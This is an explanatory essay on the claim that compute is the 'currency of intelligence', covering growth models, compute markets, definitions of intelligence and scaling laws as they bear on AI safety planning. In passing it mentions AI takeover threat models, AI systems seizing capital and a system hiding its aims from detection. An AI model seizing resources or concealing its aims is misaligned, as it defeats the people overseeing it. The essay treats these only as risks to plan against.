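# Compute as the Currency of Intelligence, and What That Means for AI Safety Planning

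## What it means to call compute the currency of intelligence

In the AI industry, compute means processing power, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform to build or run an AI system. English speakers long used the word only as a verb. The noun caught on with high-performance digital computers, according to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper in growth economics, because people needed a name for the resources a calculation takes. Some definitions, such as the one in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, also include networking and storage. Buyers around the world spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025, about 50% more than on copper, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*.

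Some executives, investors and economists treat compute as the basic input from which anyone can make intelligence, an idea expressed in the slogan that compute is a currency. If compute can be turned into intelligence, perhaps it can also be turned into AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A developer or a government could then plan safety much as a treasury plans spending, by deciding how much compute to allocate to each purpose.

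Engineers count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU), reaches roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in AI training, so one chip can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. In practice it does less, because it spends part of each hour waiting for data.

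AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data or earn a high score. Run-time compute, also called inference, operates the finished model each time somebody asks a question. Experimental compute runs research trials, in which staff compare designs before committing to a large training run. These uses can overlap, because a developer may train its next model on conversations with customers, and the same operations then serve a user and produce training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure of a company's compute, drawn up for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, customers account for 19% of the total, with a note that the company trains on 2% of that.

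### Where the claim comes from

The source of this idea is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that cannot. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, and Sutton finds the pattern again in speech recognition and computer vision. Only two kinds of method seem to him to scale without limit: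 search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which includes learning from games that a program plays against itself.

Sutton's claim is about which methods work best. He does not say that compute is enough, or that a given amount of it yields a given amount of ability. By his own account, the breakthrough in Go came only when researchers worked out how to apply search effectively at scale. He also picked his cases from fields where scaling had already worked. Investors have read more into the essay than it contains. For example, in *Bitter Economics*, Martin Casado (2025) of the venture-capital firm a16z reads the lesson as a recipe for turning large amounts of capital into working products, and thinks that AI reduces a very broad class of technical problems to "simply a matter of economics". He also says that AI is often a tremendously inefficient way to solve a problem.

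The slogan comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about reports that he wanted $7 trillion for chips. Altman replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that "compute is going to be the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. He argued that most people own one phone, so a manufacturer who made ten times as many phone chips could not sell them, but that intelligence will be more like energy, and the amount people use will depend on the price. He would have compute read his email all day if it were cheap, but might use it only to try to cure cancer if it were expensive.

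Altman moved from "compute" to "intelligence" from one sentence to the next, as if the two were the same good. Most of what is contestable in the idea comes from that step. He had been more careful a few minutes earlier, when Fridman asked whether compute or technique was the bottleneck for OpenAI's next model. Altman answered that it was always all of these together, and he credited a colleague with the description of 200 medium-sized things multiplied into one giant thing.

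By autumn 2026, companies were rationing compute internally and renting it from their rivals. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes how Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. According to people familiar with the matter, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and cloud providers began to demand multiyear commitments with as much as 30% paid upfront.

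The AI developer Anthropic rents computing capacity from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete* puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month and cites a New York Times report that Musk has privately conceded that leasing the chips pays better than using them for his own AI. His own AI research has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resource, and so does any hour of compute used for safety research.

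### Three readings of "currency"

People who call compute the currency of intelligence rarely say what they mean. They may mean that all thinking requires compute, that we can measure intelligence in units of compute, or that we can exchange compute for intelligence at a known rate, so that a buyer knows in advance how much capability the next unit will add.

Everyday money shows that each of these can hold without the other two. A woman who brings a lawsuit must pay a court fee to get a judgment, but the fee doesn't measure how much justice she receives, and no set rate converts a larger fee into a better verdict. A court that awards damages for a lost finger counts the loss in pounds, although nobody needs pounds to have a finger and nobody can buy one at that price. A shop in a Northern Irish border town may accept euros at a posted rate, although it prices everything in pounds and no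 customer needs euros to shop there.

For machines, the fuel reading is close to a truism, since an AI system that performs no operations produces nothing. It is also the reading furthest from money, which is not used up in making the things it buys. An AI system does use up compute as it thinks, which is why Altman compared compute to energy. But knowing that AI needs compute is not enough to work out how much intelligence a given amount will produce.

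The reading of compute as a unit for counting has its own literature and, recently, its own market. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) defines the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes, as a physical quantity with a measurable thermodynamic cost, so that one can do calculations about the AI economy as engineers do about energy supply. Exchanges prefer to count chip time. "Compute has become the currency of the AI age," an executive said when CME Group (2026), the derivatives exchange, announced futures contracts on compute. One contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or a month on a single chip, according to the exchange's product page, *The new currency for the AI economy*.

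Neither GPU-hours nor tokens measure intelligence. A poor model can occupy a chip for as long as a good one, and a foolish answer can use as many tokens as a wise one. The GPU-hour is also a loose measure of computing. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the US futures regulator's preliminary view that compute may still lack fungibility (the property that any unit is as good as any other), standardisation and sufficient liquidity. It also leaves open whether the traded good should be rented chips or a stated volume of tokens. CME had planned to launch GPU futures on 5 October 2026, but Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that it would not have approval by then. The CFTC's review runs to 8 January 2027, according to a company press release, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled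 GPU Compute Futures* (2026), which announced that similar contracts had begun trading on a European venue on 3 December. If compute were a currency, traders would price other things in it, but in these markets they price compute in ordinary money.

The exchange reading matters most for planning, and it is the hardest to establish. *Compute As Money*, an essay that compares the two point by point, says that money converts into other things because people accept it, while compute converts because an AI system does work with it. The rate therefore depends on which system is running, and a better algorithm changes it immediately for everyone who has that algorithm. The rate also changes over time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a case where the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just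 under $1,000 in ten. A changing rate can still be known if it changes regularly. But this calculation covers only today's abilities, and the same paper warns that more advanced systems may need much more compute.

Economists usually also say that money should store value, but compute does this badly. *Compute As Money* points out that chips wear out and newer ones make them obsolete. Unused chip time is also lost, so a developer can't save idle GPU-hours from 2026 for safety work in 2030, as it could with dollars.

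### Is there an economics of cognition?

No established field called the "economics of cognition" studies compute as the input to thinking. The nearest name in use is cognitive economics, which Johnson, Schotanus and Kelso (2024) describe as an emerging interdisciplinary field that applies the tools of cognitive science to people's economic and social decisions. *Cognitive Economics*, a University of Michigan abstract, defines it as the economics of what is in people's minds, with survey data as its characteristic evidence and the finiteness of human cognition as a main theme.

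Research on compute is spread across three literatures that developed separately. In one, growth economists study how output and wages change as machines take over tasks, and some now use the compute a task requires to measure how hard it is to automate.

A second group treats AI research itself as a kind of production, with researchers and computers as inputs and better systems as output. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI progress with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. The power on compute is 0.2, a value taken from a separate data source, so doubling compute with the same number of researchers would raise research output by about 15%. The paper describes the fit as remarkable for such a simple model, but notes that nobody has a good estimate of how much compute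 AI research has used.

The third literature studies the economics of thinking, and it comes closest to the idea in the phrase. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, describe cognition as the productive use of scarce mental resources. A person new to the video game Tetris draws on many of them, including working memory, which is general-purpose but scarce. With practice, the brain shifts the work to specialised capacities such as perception, much as a factory's costs fall as it builds more warships. On one theory they discuss, the unpleasant feeling of mental effort signals opportunity cost, meaning what else the mind could be doing. A related method, resource-rational analysis, works out the best strategy for a thinker who uses up limited resources with each extra piece of information, then checks whether people follow it. The approach extends easily to machines, and Wojtowicz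 and Loewenstein expect digital technology to manufacture "artificial mental resources at scale". Their letter also uses the word "currency", but for the pleasure and pain by which the brain trades off hunger against curiosity, while attention and memory are among the resources it uses.

### The argument in five premises

Moving from the slogan "compute is the currency of intelligence" to a plan for AI safety requires several assumptions. No single author defends them all, so the version here is a reconstruction from claims that different people make separately.

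1. Computation can do all cognitive work.
2. Compute buys capability at a knowable rate.
3. No other input is the tighter limit.
4. Safety work is cognitive work, so compute buys it too.
5. People can see compute, count it and divide it.

Therefore developers and governments can plan safety as an allocation of compute.

Premise 1 holds that enough compute can do any kind of thinking, which is a much stronger claim than the fuel reading, that all machine thinking needs compute. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* builds this premise into its baseline model, where the preferred explanation of why a task resists automation is its compute intensity, the amount of computation the task requires. The economist Pascual Restrepo starts his model of growth after AGI (AI that can do all economically valuable work) from a similar assumption. Under this assumption, if machines cannot do a task, it is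 because they do not yet have enough compute for it. This is a convenient modelling choice that no experiment has established for cognitive work as a whole.

The second premise is the exchange reading. Its best-known support is scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to the size of its training run. The exchange rate can be knowable but low, as the exponent of 0.2 suggests. The premise requires only that a planner can forecast what the next unit of compute will add to abilities that somebody cares about.

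Most objections are to premise 3. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the binding constraint on growth is now human verification bandwidth, the capacity to validate and audit what machines produce. Casado names electrical power as the primary limit on scaling. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* regards labour as the most underappreciated input. The power objection is weaker than the other two, because a power shortage is indirectly a compute shortage, and more money and time can relieve it. If the limit is people, extra chips may be of little use until someone can check their output. Economists measure how far compute can replace people with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input readily replaces another and below 1 when each needs the other.

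Premise 4 extends the argument to safety, and OpenAI relied on something like it in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Part of the premise is plainly true, since safety researchers need chips to run experiments. The doubt is about the word "buys". Catalini and colleagues expect machines to take over any work that a metric can capture. If they are right, safety work that lacks a good metric will be the last that compute can do, and detecting whether a capable system is hiding its aims may be work of that kind.

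It is hard to check how companies use their chips, though premise 5 looks like the safest of the five because chips are physical objects in large buildings. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log the GPU-hours, chip type and type of work for each workload, and let an auditor check the log. They doubt that the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, though they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. The log must also record what the work was for, but a chip runs capability research (work meant to make systems more powerful) exactly as it runs safety research.

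Two works from late 2026 apply this conclusion. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether capability research or customers should give up compute when safety research needs more. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they split their compute and then shift it away from capability research. Neither work makes the whole argument. Gan assumes that safety research builds knowledge that lowers later danger. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI systems speed up AI research, by roughly a year. They think that year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to build a more durable regime.

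## How economic models treat compute

Some growth economists assume premise 1, that computation can do all cognitive work, and derive what would then happen to wages and output. Restrepo (2025) does this with a very simple model in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

### If compute can do every job

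In Restrepo's model the economy produces output by completing many kinds of work, from growing food to treating patients. People can supply the work or computers can. If a computer needs α units of compute to match one unit of human work, then

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

The compute needed to do a kind of work, α, is infinite if no machine can do that work. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of valuable work, so AGI is the knowledge of how to do the work with compute, and compute is the input. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

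A finite α means only that a machine could do the job, perhaps with an absurd amount of compute. Restrepo covers physical work by letting computers control machinery and, where necessary, treating "compute" as a bundle of energy and computing. For work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, he argues that enough compute can make up for whatever the machine lacks, which amounts to giving the work a very large α.

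An economist can describe any shortfall in machines as a large α, which makes the premise hard to refute. This description also fits some services badly. A machine might write a better apology than your brother can, but it would not come from him. How much such cases matter depends on the chapter's central distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work.

Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the quantity of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, advancing science and defending the country. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, design, judicial work and possibly academic economics. If work that machines can never do, such as apologizing to a brother, is supplementary, the economy can keep growing without ever more of it. If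 some of that work is a bottleneck, the people who do it will earn more and more as everything else becomes plentiful.

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do any kind of work, and he proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. An invented economy with 100 workers and two jobs, drafting and checking, illustrates why. Its output is the square root of drafting times checking, so it needs both. Matching one worker takes one unit of compute at drafting and four at checking.

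With no computers, half of the 100 workers draft and half check. Output is 50, and each worker earns 0.5. If the economy gains 600 units of compute, all the workers check, because a worker saves four units of compute by checking and only one by drafting. Their work is equivalent to 400 units of compute, so the economy has in effect 1,000 units to divide. Half goes to each job, which yields 500 units of drafting and 125 of checking, for an output of 250. Workers do 100 of the 125 units of checking, and machines do the rest.

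Workers specialise in checking, where they have the advantage, but machines have to both draft and check. There are only 100 workers, so if machines only drafted, unchecked drafts would pile up. The usual intuition about trade, that humans and machines will each specialise, therefore fails here.

Past 400 units of compute, output in this economy is simply (compute + 400) ÷ 4. Restrepo derives the general version:

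output = A × (compute + the compute that human work saves)

Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's contributions to output. After AGI, their contributions add up, because both are quantities of the same thing. The output from one more unit of compute settles at a constant, so output becomes linear in compute and in the long run grows at the same rate as compute. Supplementary work left to people also adds to output, but only up to a limit.

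The same equation determines wages. An employer will not pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the work, and that cost is the output the compute could have produced elsewhere. So the wage converges to A times the compute needed to reproduce the worker's most compute-intensive skill. People who do unautomated supplementary work earn less than this cap, since otherwise firms would automate that work too. Because the number of workers is fixed and their wages are capped, labour's share of income approaches zero as total income grows.

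The table runs the invented economy with more and more compute, first where machines can check and then where they never can.

| Compute | Output if machines can check | Wage | Labour share | Output if they cannot | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 600 | 250 | 1.00 | 40% | 245 | 1.22 | 50% |
| 9,600 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 4% | 980 | 4.90 | 50% |
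| 99,600 | 25,000 | 1.00 | 0.4% | 3,156 | 15.78 | 50% |

The three results, linear output, capped wages and a vanishing labour share, fail if even one essential job can't be automated. They depend on little else, and Restrepo shows that they hold for any way of combining the kinds of work, as long as doubling every input doubles output. The chapter isn't evidence that compute is the basic input to thinking, because Restrepo assumes this and derives the consequences.

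The row for 600 units also shows how the change could hurt workers. If engineers discover how to automate checking at that point, output rises by 2% and the wage falls from 1.22 to 1.00. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition, in which compute is plentiful and firms adopt each new method at once. Wages can jump up or down during such a transition, but they always fall when machines become able to do the last task that a worker's skill covers, as checking is here. If the method already exists and compute is scarce, firms start to automate checking only when compute reaches 400 units. The wage is already 1.00 by then and stays there, so it doesn't drop suddenly.

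Restrepo also works out how an efficient economy would divide its compute between production and science, which is the sort of plan that the slogan about currency seems to promise. His formula for the long-run share that goes to science is

g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

where g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With compute growing 30% a year, a 2% discount rate and both β and γ equal to 1, science gets about 48%. The formula has no place for danger, since nothing in the model can go wrong, although Restrepo does list reducing existential risk among the bottleneck work that an AGI economy might direct compute towards.

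### What a person's work would cost

The wage result converts people into compute at a rate that should be possible to estimate. Nvidia's H100 is a convenient unit. Its datasheet lists a peak of 989 trillion operations a second (about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in one common number format and 1,979 trillion in another. The H100's implied rent was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

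If matching a person takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip can do the work, and the implied wage is $2.95 an hour, or $5,900 for a year of 2,000 hours. That is below the legal minimum in most rich countries. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the employer needs 100 chips, and the implied wage is $295 an hour, or $590,000 a year, which is about what a senior surgeon earns.

Both figures are within Restrepo's range. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one place and at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another, and the wider range would put the wage between $2.95 and $2,950 an hour.

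The rent is also uncertain, but far less so than the estimates of the brain's compute, which differ by a factor of a thousand. In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, less than a third higher (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Prices also vary by chip generation, provider, type of service and contract, as S&P Global Energy noted when it announced daily price assessments for rented chips. Today's rent is also only a stand-in for Restrepo's A, the price that compute would settle at after AGI, and he expects A to fall along the way if compute is the scarce input.

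A deeper problem with using the brain is that α is the compute a machine needs to do the work, and the machine need not work as a brain does. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that generating one token takes roughly 10¹² operations, and they cite research that the average person speaks about 16,000 words a day. That is about 21,000 tokens, which an H100 at its peak rate could produce in some 20 seconds for less than two cents. The calculation ignores the quality of the words, but it shows how far α can be from any estimate of the brain's compute. To find α, someone has to build the system, see whether it does the job and measure how much compute it used, because a chip's specifications don't provide that information.

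By Restrepo's figures, the economy is also still far from his limit. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ FLOP/s. Eight billion brains at the lowest estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴, which is 8,000 times as much. At the highest estimate, they come to 8 million times as much. Counted this way, people still supply more than 99.9% of the total even at the lowest estimate, so the cap on labour's share hardly binds yet.

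### Hardware and thinking as separate inputs

Restrepo's model has no separate place for thinking, because compute turns into whatever work the economy needs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, keep the two apart. In their production function,

output = F(physical capital, G(human thinking, AI))

In this model, chips count as physical capital, along with robots, buildings and ordinary machines. AI means the software, which the model groups with human thinking as cognitive input. Cognitive input supplies instructions, and physical capital carries them out. The model therefore treats compute as equipment that thought uses.

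Some economic models assume that hardware and thinking are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In a simple version, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, so 100 units of each produce an output of 100. Increasing thinking tenfold raises output to only about 182, and the owners of hardware then collect 91% of the income. No amount of thinking can raise output above 200 without more hardware.

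The long-run division of income depends on whether AI can replace human thinking in every essential task. If it can, AI software grows until only hardware is scarce. Physical capital's share of income then goes to 1, and the shares of human work and AI software go to 0. If AI remains a tool, or if people must still do some essential tasks, human thinking is the scarce input and its share settles at a positive level, while AI software's share still goes to 0.

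For full automation, Growiec and colleagues and Restrepo start from opposite descriptions but reach nearly the same conclusion, that output ends up proportional to hardware and the hardware's owners collect the income. They agree because both models assume that AI does everything essential. However, they define the hardware differently. Restrepo's compute implicitly includes energy and the control of machinery, while physical capital in Growiec and colleagues' model includes robots and structures as well as chips. Neither result therefore shows that the scarce input will be FLOP in particular rather than, for example, robot arms.

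Treating compute and intelligence as separate goods matters for policy even where models agree on the long-run outcome. Growiec and colleagues compare a tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, with a tax on capital, including chips and robots. The token tax may reduce inequality more at first, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of capital. But it becomes irrelevant in the long run, because AI software's share of income shrinks toward zero. A government that treated compute and intelligence as the same good would have no reason to expect the two taxes to have different effects.

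Their policy analysis also assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover. Without that assumption, they consider an economy in which AI systems own a growing share of the capital, or seize it, and human redistribution policies no longer matter.

### Thinking until it stops paying

In these growth models the question is how much thinking an economy can do. A line of research in computer science, which psychologists later took up, starts with a single thinker who has to decide when to stop. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each step of a computation as an action with a value. A computation changes nothing in the world by itself. It is worth doing only because it may lead the thinker to choose a better action. Hence their definition:

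value of a computation = expected gain from the better choice − cost of the time it takes

The rule is to keep thinking while this is positive and to act as soon as it is not.

Suppose a firm must choose between two suppliers. It expects to save $100 with the first. The second would save either $60 or $120, with equal odds, for an average of $90. Without further analysis, the firm picks the first. A simulation would reveal which figure is right. Half the time it would show $120 and the firm would switch. Otherwise the firm would stay with the first supplier and save $100, so the average saving rises to $110. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than $10. If the second supplier would instead save either $85 or $95, the average is still $90 and the simulation uses just as much compute, but it is worth nothing because the firm would choose the first supplier whatever the result.

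In this framework, the currency is utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, and compute is a cost measured in utility. The firm in the example got $10 of value from a computation in one case and nothing from the identical computation in the other, so a given amount of compute does not improve decisions by a fixed amount. Restrepo's model applies to the cost side of the rule. When compute is scarce, the cost of a minute's thinking is the output that the chips could have produced elsewhere in that minute.

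The rule is hard to apply because estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress with approximations, such as judging each step as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This can make the program stop too early when two steps would help only if taken together.

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people. Among the mental strategies a human brain could run, they look for the one that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and mental effort it uses. Some apparent errors then look like sensible ways to save effort. For example, someone who estimates a quantity by adjusting a number she has just heard may adjust it too little because further adjustment would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.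 However, a researcher who is free to choose the costs can make nearly any behaviour look optimal. The approach is most persuasive when researchers fix the costs beforehand and the theory predicts something new.

The stopping rule also weakens a mathematical objection to premise 1. Litowitz and colleagues point out that for many problems, including optimal scheduling, the compute needed for an exact answer probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem with 100 elements takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations, an H100 at peak speed would need about 40 million years, and each additional element would double that, so growth in compute can't keep up for long. But human schedulers don't find exact answers either. They stop when a timetable is good enough, and premise 1 requires only that machines match what people do.

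### Why stop at compute?

Chips are made of silicon and copper and run on electricity. If compute is the basic input to intelligence because intelligence needs it, then energy seems more basic still, because compute needs energy. Litowitz and colleagues trace the chain from photon to atom to chip to power to token to question to value, and physics gives no reason to treat the chip as the basic input. Even in the growth models, Restrepo has to include energy in his definition of compute.

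Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AI and go on producing as before. This holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and electricity, its workers must compete with data centres for them, and AGI could leave workers poorer. Restrepo thinks the losses would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and electricity.

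The best reply to the objection that energy is more basic than compute is that economists don't use "basic" to mean physically first. Nurses need food to work, but hospitals plan staffing by counting nurses rather than calories, because food is cheap, nearly any food will do, and more of it doesn't produce more nursing. Electricity has a similar relation to compute. Chips run equally well on power from gas or sunlight, and neither source can produce computation without a chip.

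Erasing a bit of information takes a tiny, fixed minimum of energy, but Litowitz and colleagues calculate that present systems use about 10¹⁹ times that minimum for each token. The physical minimum therefore doesn't help planners, who can tell very little about how much thinking a joule will support until they know which chip and model will use it.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, which costs about five cents an hour at the US industrial rate of roughly seven cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than 2% of the $2.95 hourly rent, so the rent would barely need to rise if the price of power doubled. Litowitz and colleagues put the electricity bill for all US AI in 2028 at about $23 billion, on the highest projection of demand, and regard that as a small fraction of what they expect the industry to earn.

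They also argue, on weaker evidence, that the number of installed chips was the limit in 2024. They estimate that the world used about 125 tokens per person per day, while the electricity that AI consumed in the United States could have produced 44,500. But chips had already used that electricity, so a shortage of chips can't explain the gap. More likely, they underestimated the number of tokens or the energy used per token. The price comparison doesn't depend on either figure.

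This depends on power being available at that price. Litowitz and colleagues note that data centres have a limited supply of power, so operators compete on tokens per watt. Copper could become a limit too, because a large AI data centre can need up to 50,000 tons of it and a new mine takes 15 to 20 years to open, while a new generation of chips arrives about every two years. Growiec and colleagues define the bottleneck as the slowest-growing essential input. By that definition, the bottleneck can shift from chips to copper or grid connections even if what thinking requires stays the same.

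A planner who ignores energy because only the computing it makes possible matters could, by the same reasoning, ignore FLOP and count the tokens or correct answers that the computing produces. Compute is still a practical unit for planning because it is scarce, people can count it before they know what it will produce, and its owners can move it from one use to another. A developer whose chips are waiting for a grid connection is short of power instead, and would do better to plan in megawatts until it arrives.

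## How much capability a unit of compute buys

To measure how much capability compute produces, we need a unit for each. We can measure compute in FLOP, but there is no agreed unit for intelligence. The two best-known formal definitions even differ on what kind of thing intelligence is, since one scores a system on how well it performs and the other on how little information it needs to become good at something new.

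### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed what psychologists and AI researchers had meant by intelligence and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, as a game does. Their formula is

intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

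V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

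Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for compute. They think that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they do want AI researchers to look for the most intelligence per unit of compute, a ratio that planners would like to know.

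Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K in general. Two agents can also swap places in the ranking if someone writes the programs in a different language. The weights are open to dispute too. They express Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that step but welcomes the emphasis on many environments. Most people would want a hospital ward to count for more than a coin-matching game, even though the ward has no short description.

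Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the complaint that developers can buy skill. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, a system can reach any score on a task its developers know in advance, and then fail at the next task. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency at acquiring skills. For each task, the score is roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

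and the final figure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on tasks that people value. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it picked up in practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7, the first is twice as intelligent at that game, because 0.4 is half of 0.8.

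On this definition, using more compute does not necessarily make a system more intelligent, because extra training compute usually goes into extra data, which raises skill and experience together. But Chollet's formula has no term for compute, so a system that reached a higher skill from the same data by computing for longer would get a higher score. He mentions computational efficiency as something others could add where computation is expensive.

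Chollet also describes intelligence as "a conversion rate" between information and the ability to handle new situations. If he is right, calling compute the currency of intelligence is misleading, because nobody can buy an amount of a rate. Compute buys skill, which is what matters for many safety purposes, since a system that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if it learned inefficiently. Learning efficiency matters more when nobody knows which tasks the system will face.

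Neither approach is a reliable measure on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions and finds that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them. Chollet's definition can be so narrow that it measures only aptitude at the kind of abstract puzzle used in his own ARC-AGI tests.

### The measures in use

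In practice, researchers use stand-ins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a capabilities index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then looked for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit

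score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α is how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

The index has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, at zero. The size of the unit is also arbitrary. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so GPT-4's score of 1.60 and GPT-5's score of 2.65 don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more intelligent.

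Models also differ in ways that a single number doesn't show. On the published index, which uses a different scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A developer who wanted an engineer and one who wanted a mathematician would therefore disagree about which company's compute had produced more useful capability.

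Time horizons are easier to understand. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes skilled people and then finds the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts this quantity fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, through the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

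That gives about four minutes of human work for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Planners can reason about hours of human work, although a task that takes people an hour may not be equally hard for a machine.

Tokens are the easiest of these units to count because AI companies bill by them, but measuring what the tokens achieved requires counting finished tasks.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the best evidence that the exchange rate is knowable. They describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score the predictions with a loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. The law is

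L = E + A·C^(−φ)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The constant A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how fast that part falls as compute increases.

The reducible error, L − E, equals A·C^(−φ). To halve it, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/φ), which is about ten if φ is 0.3. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase, so cutting the reducible error to a quarter takes about a hundred times the original compute.

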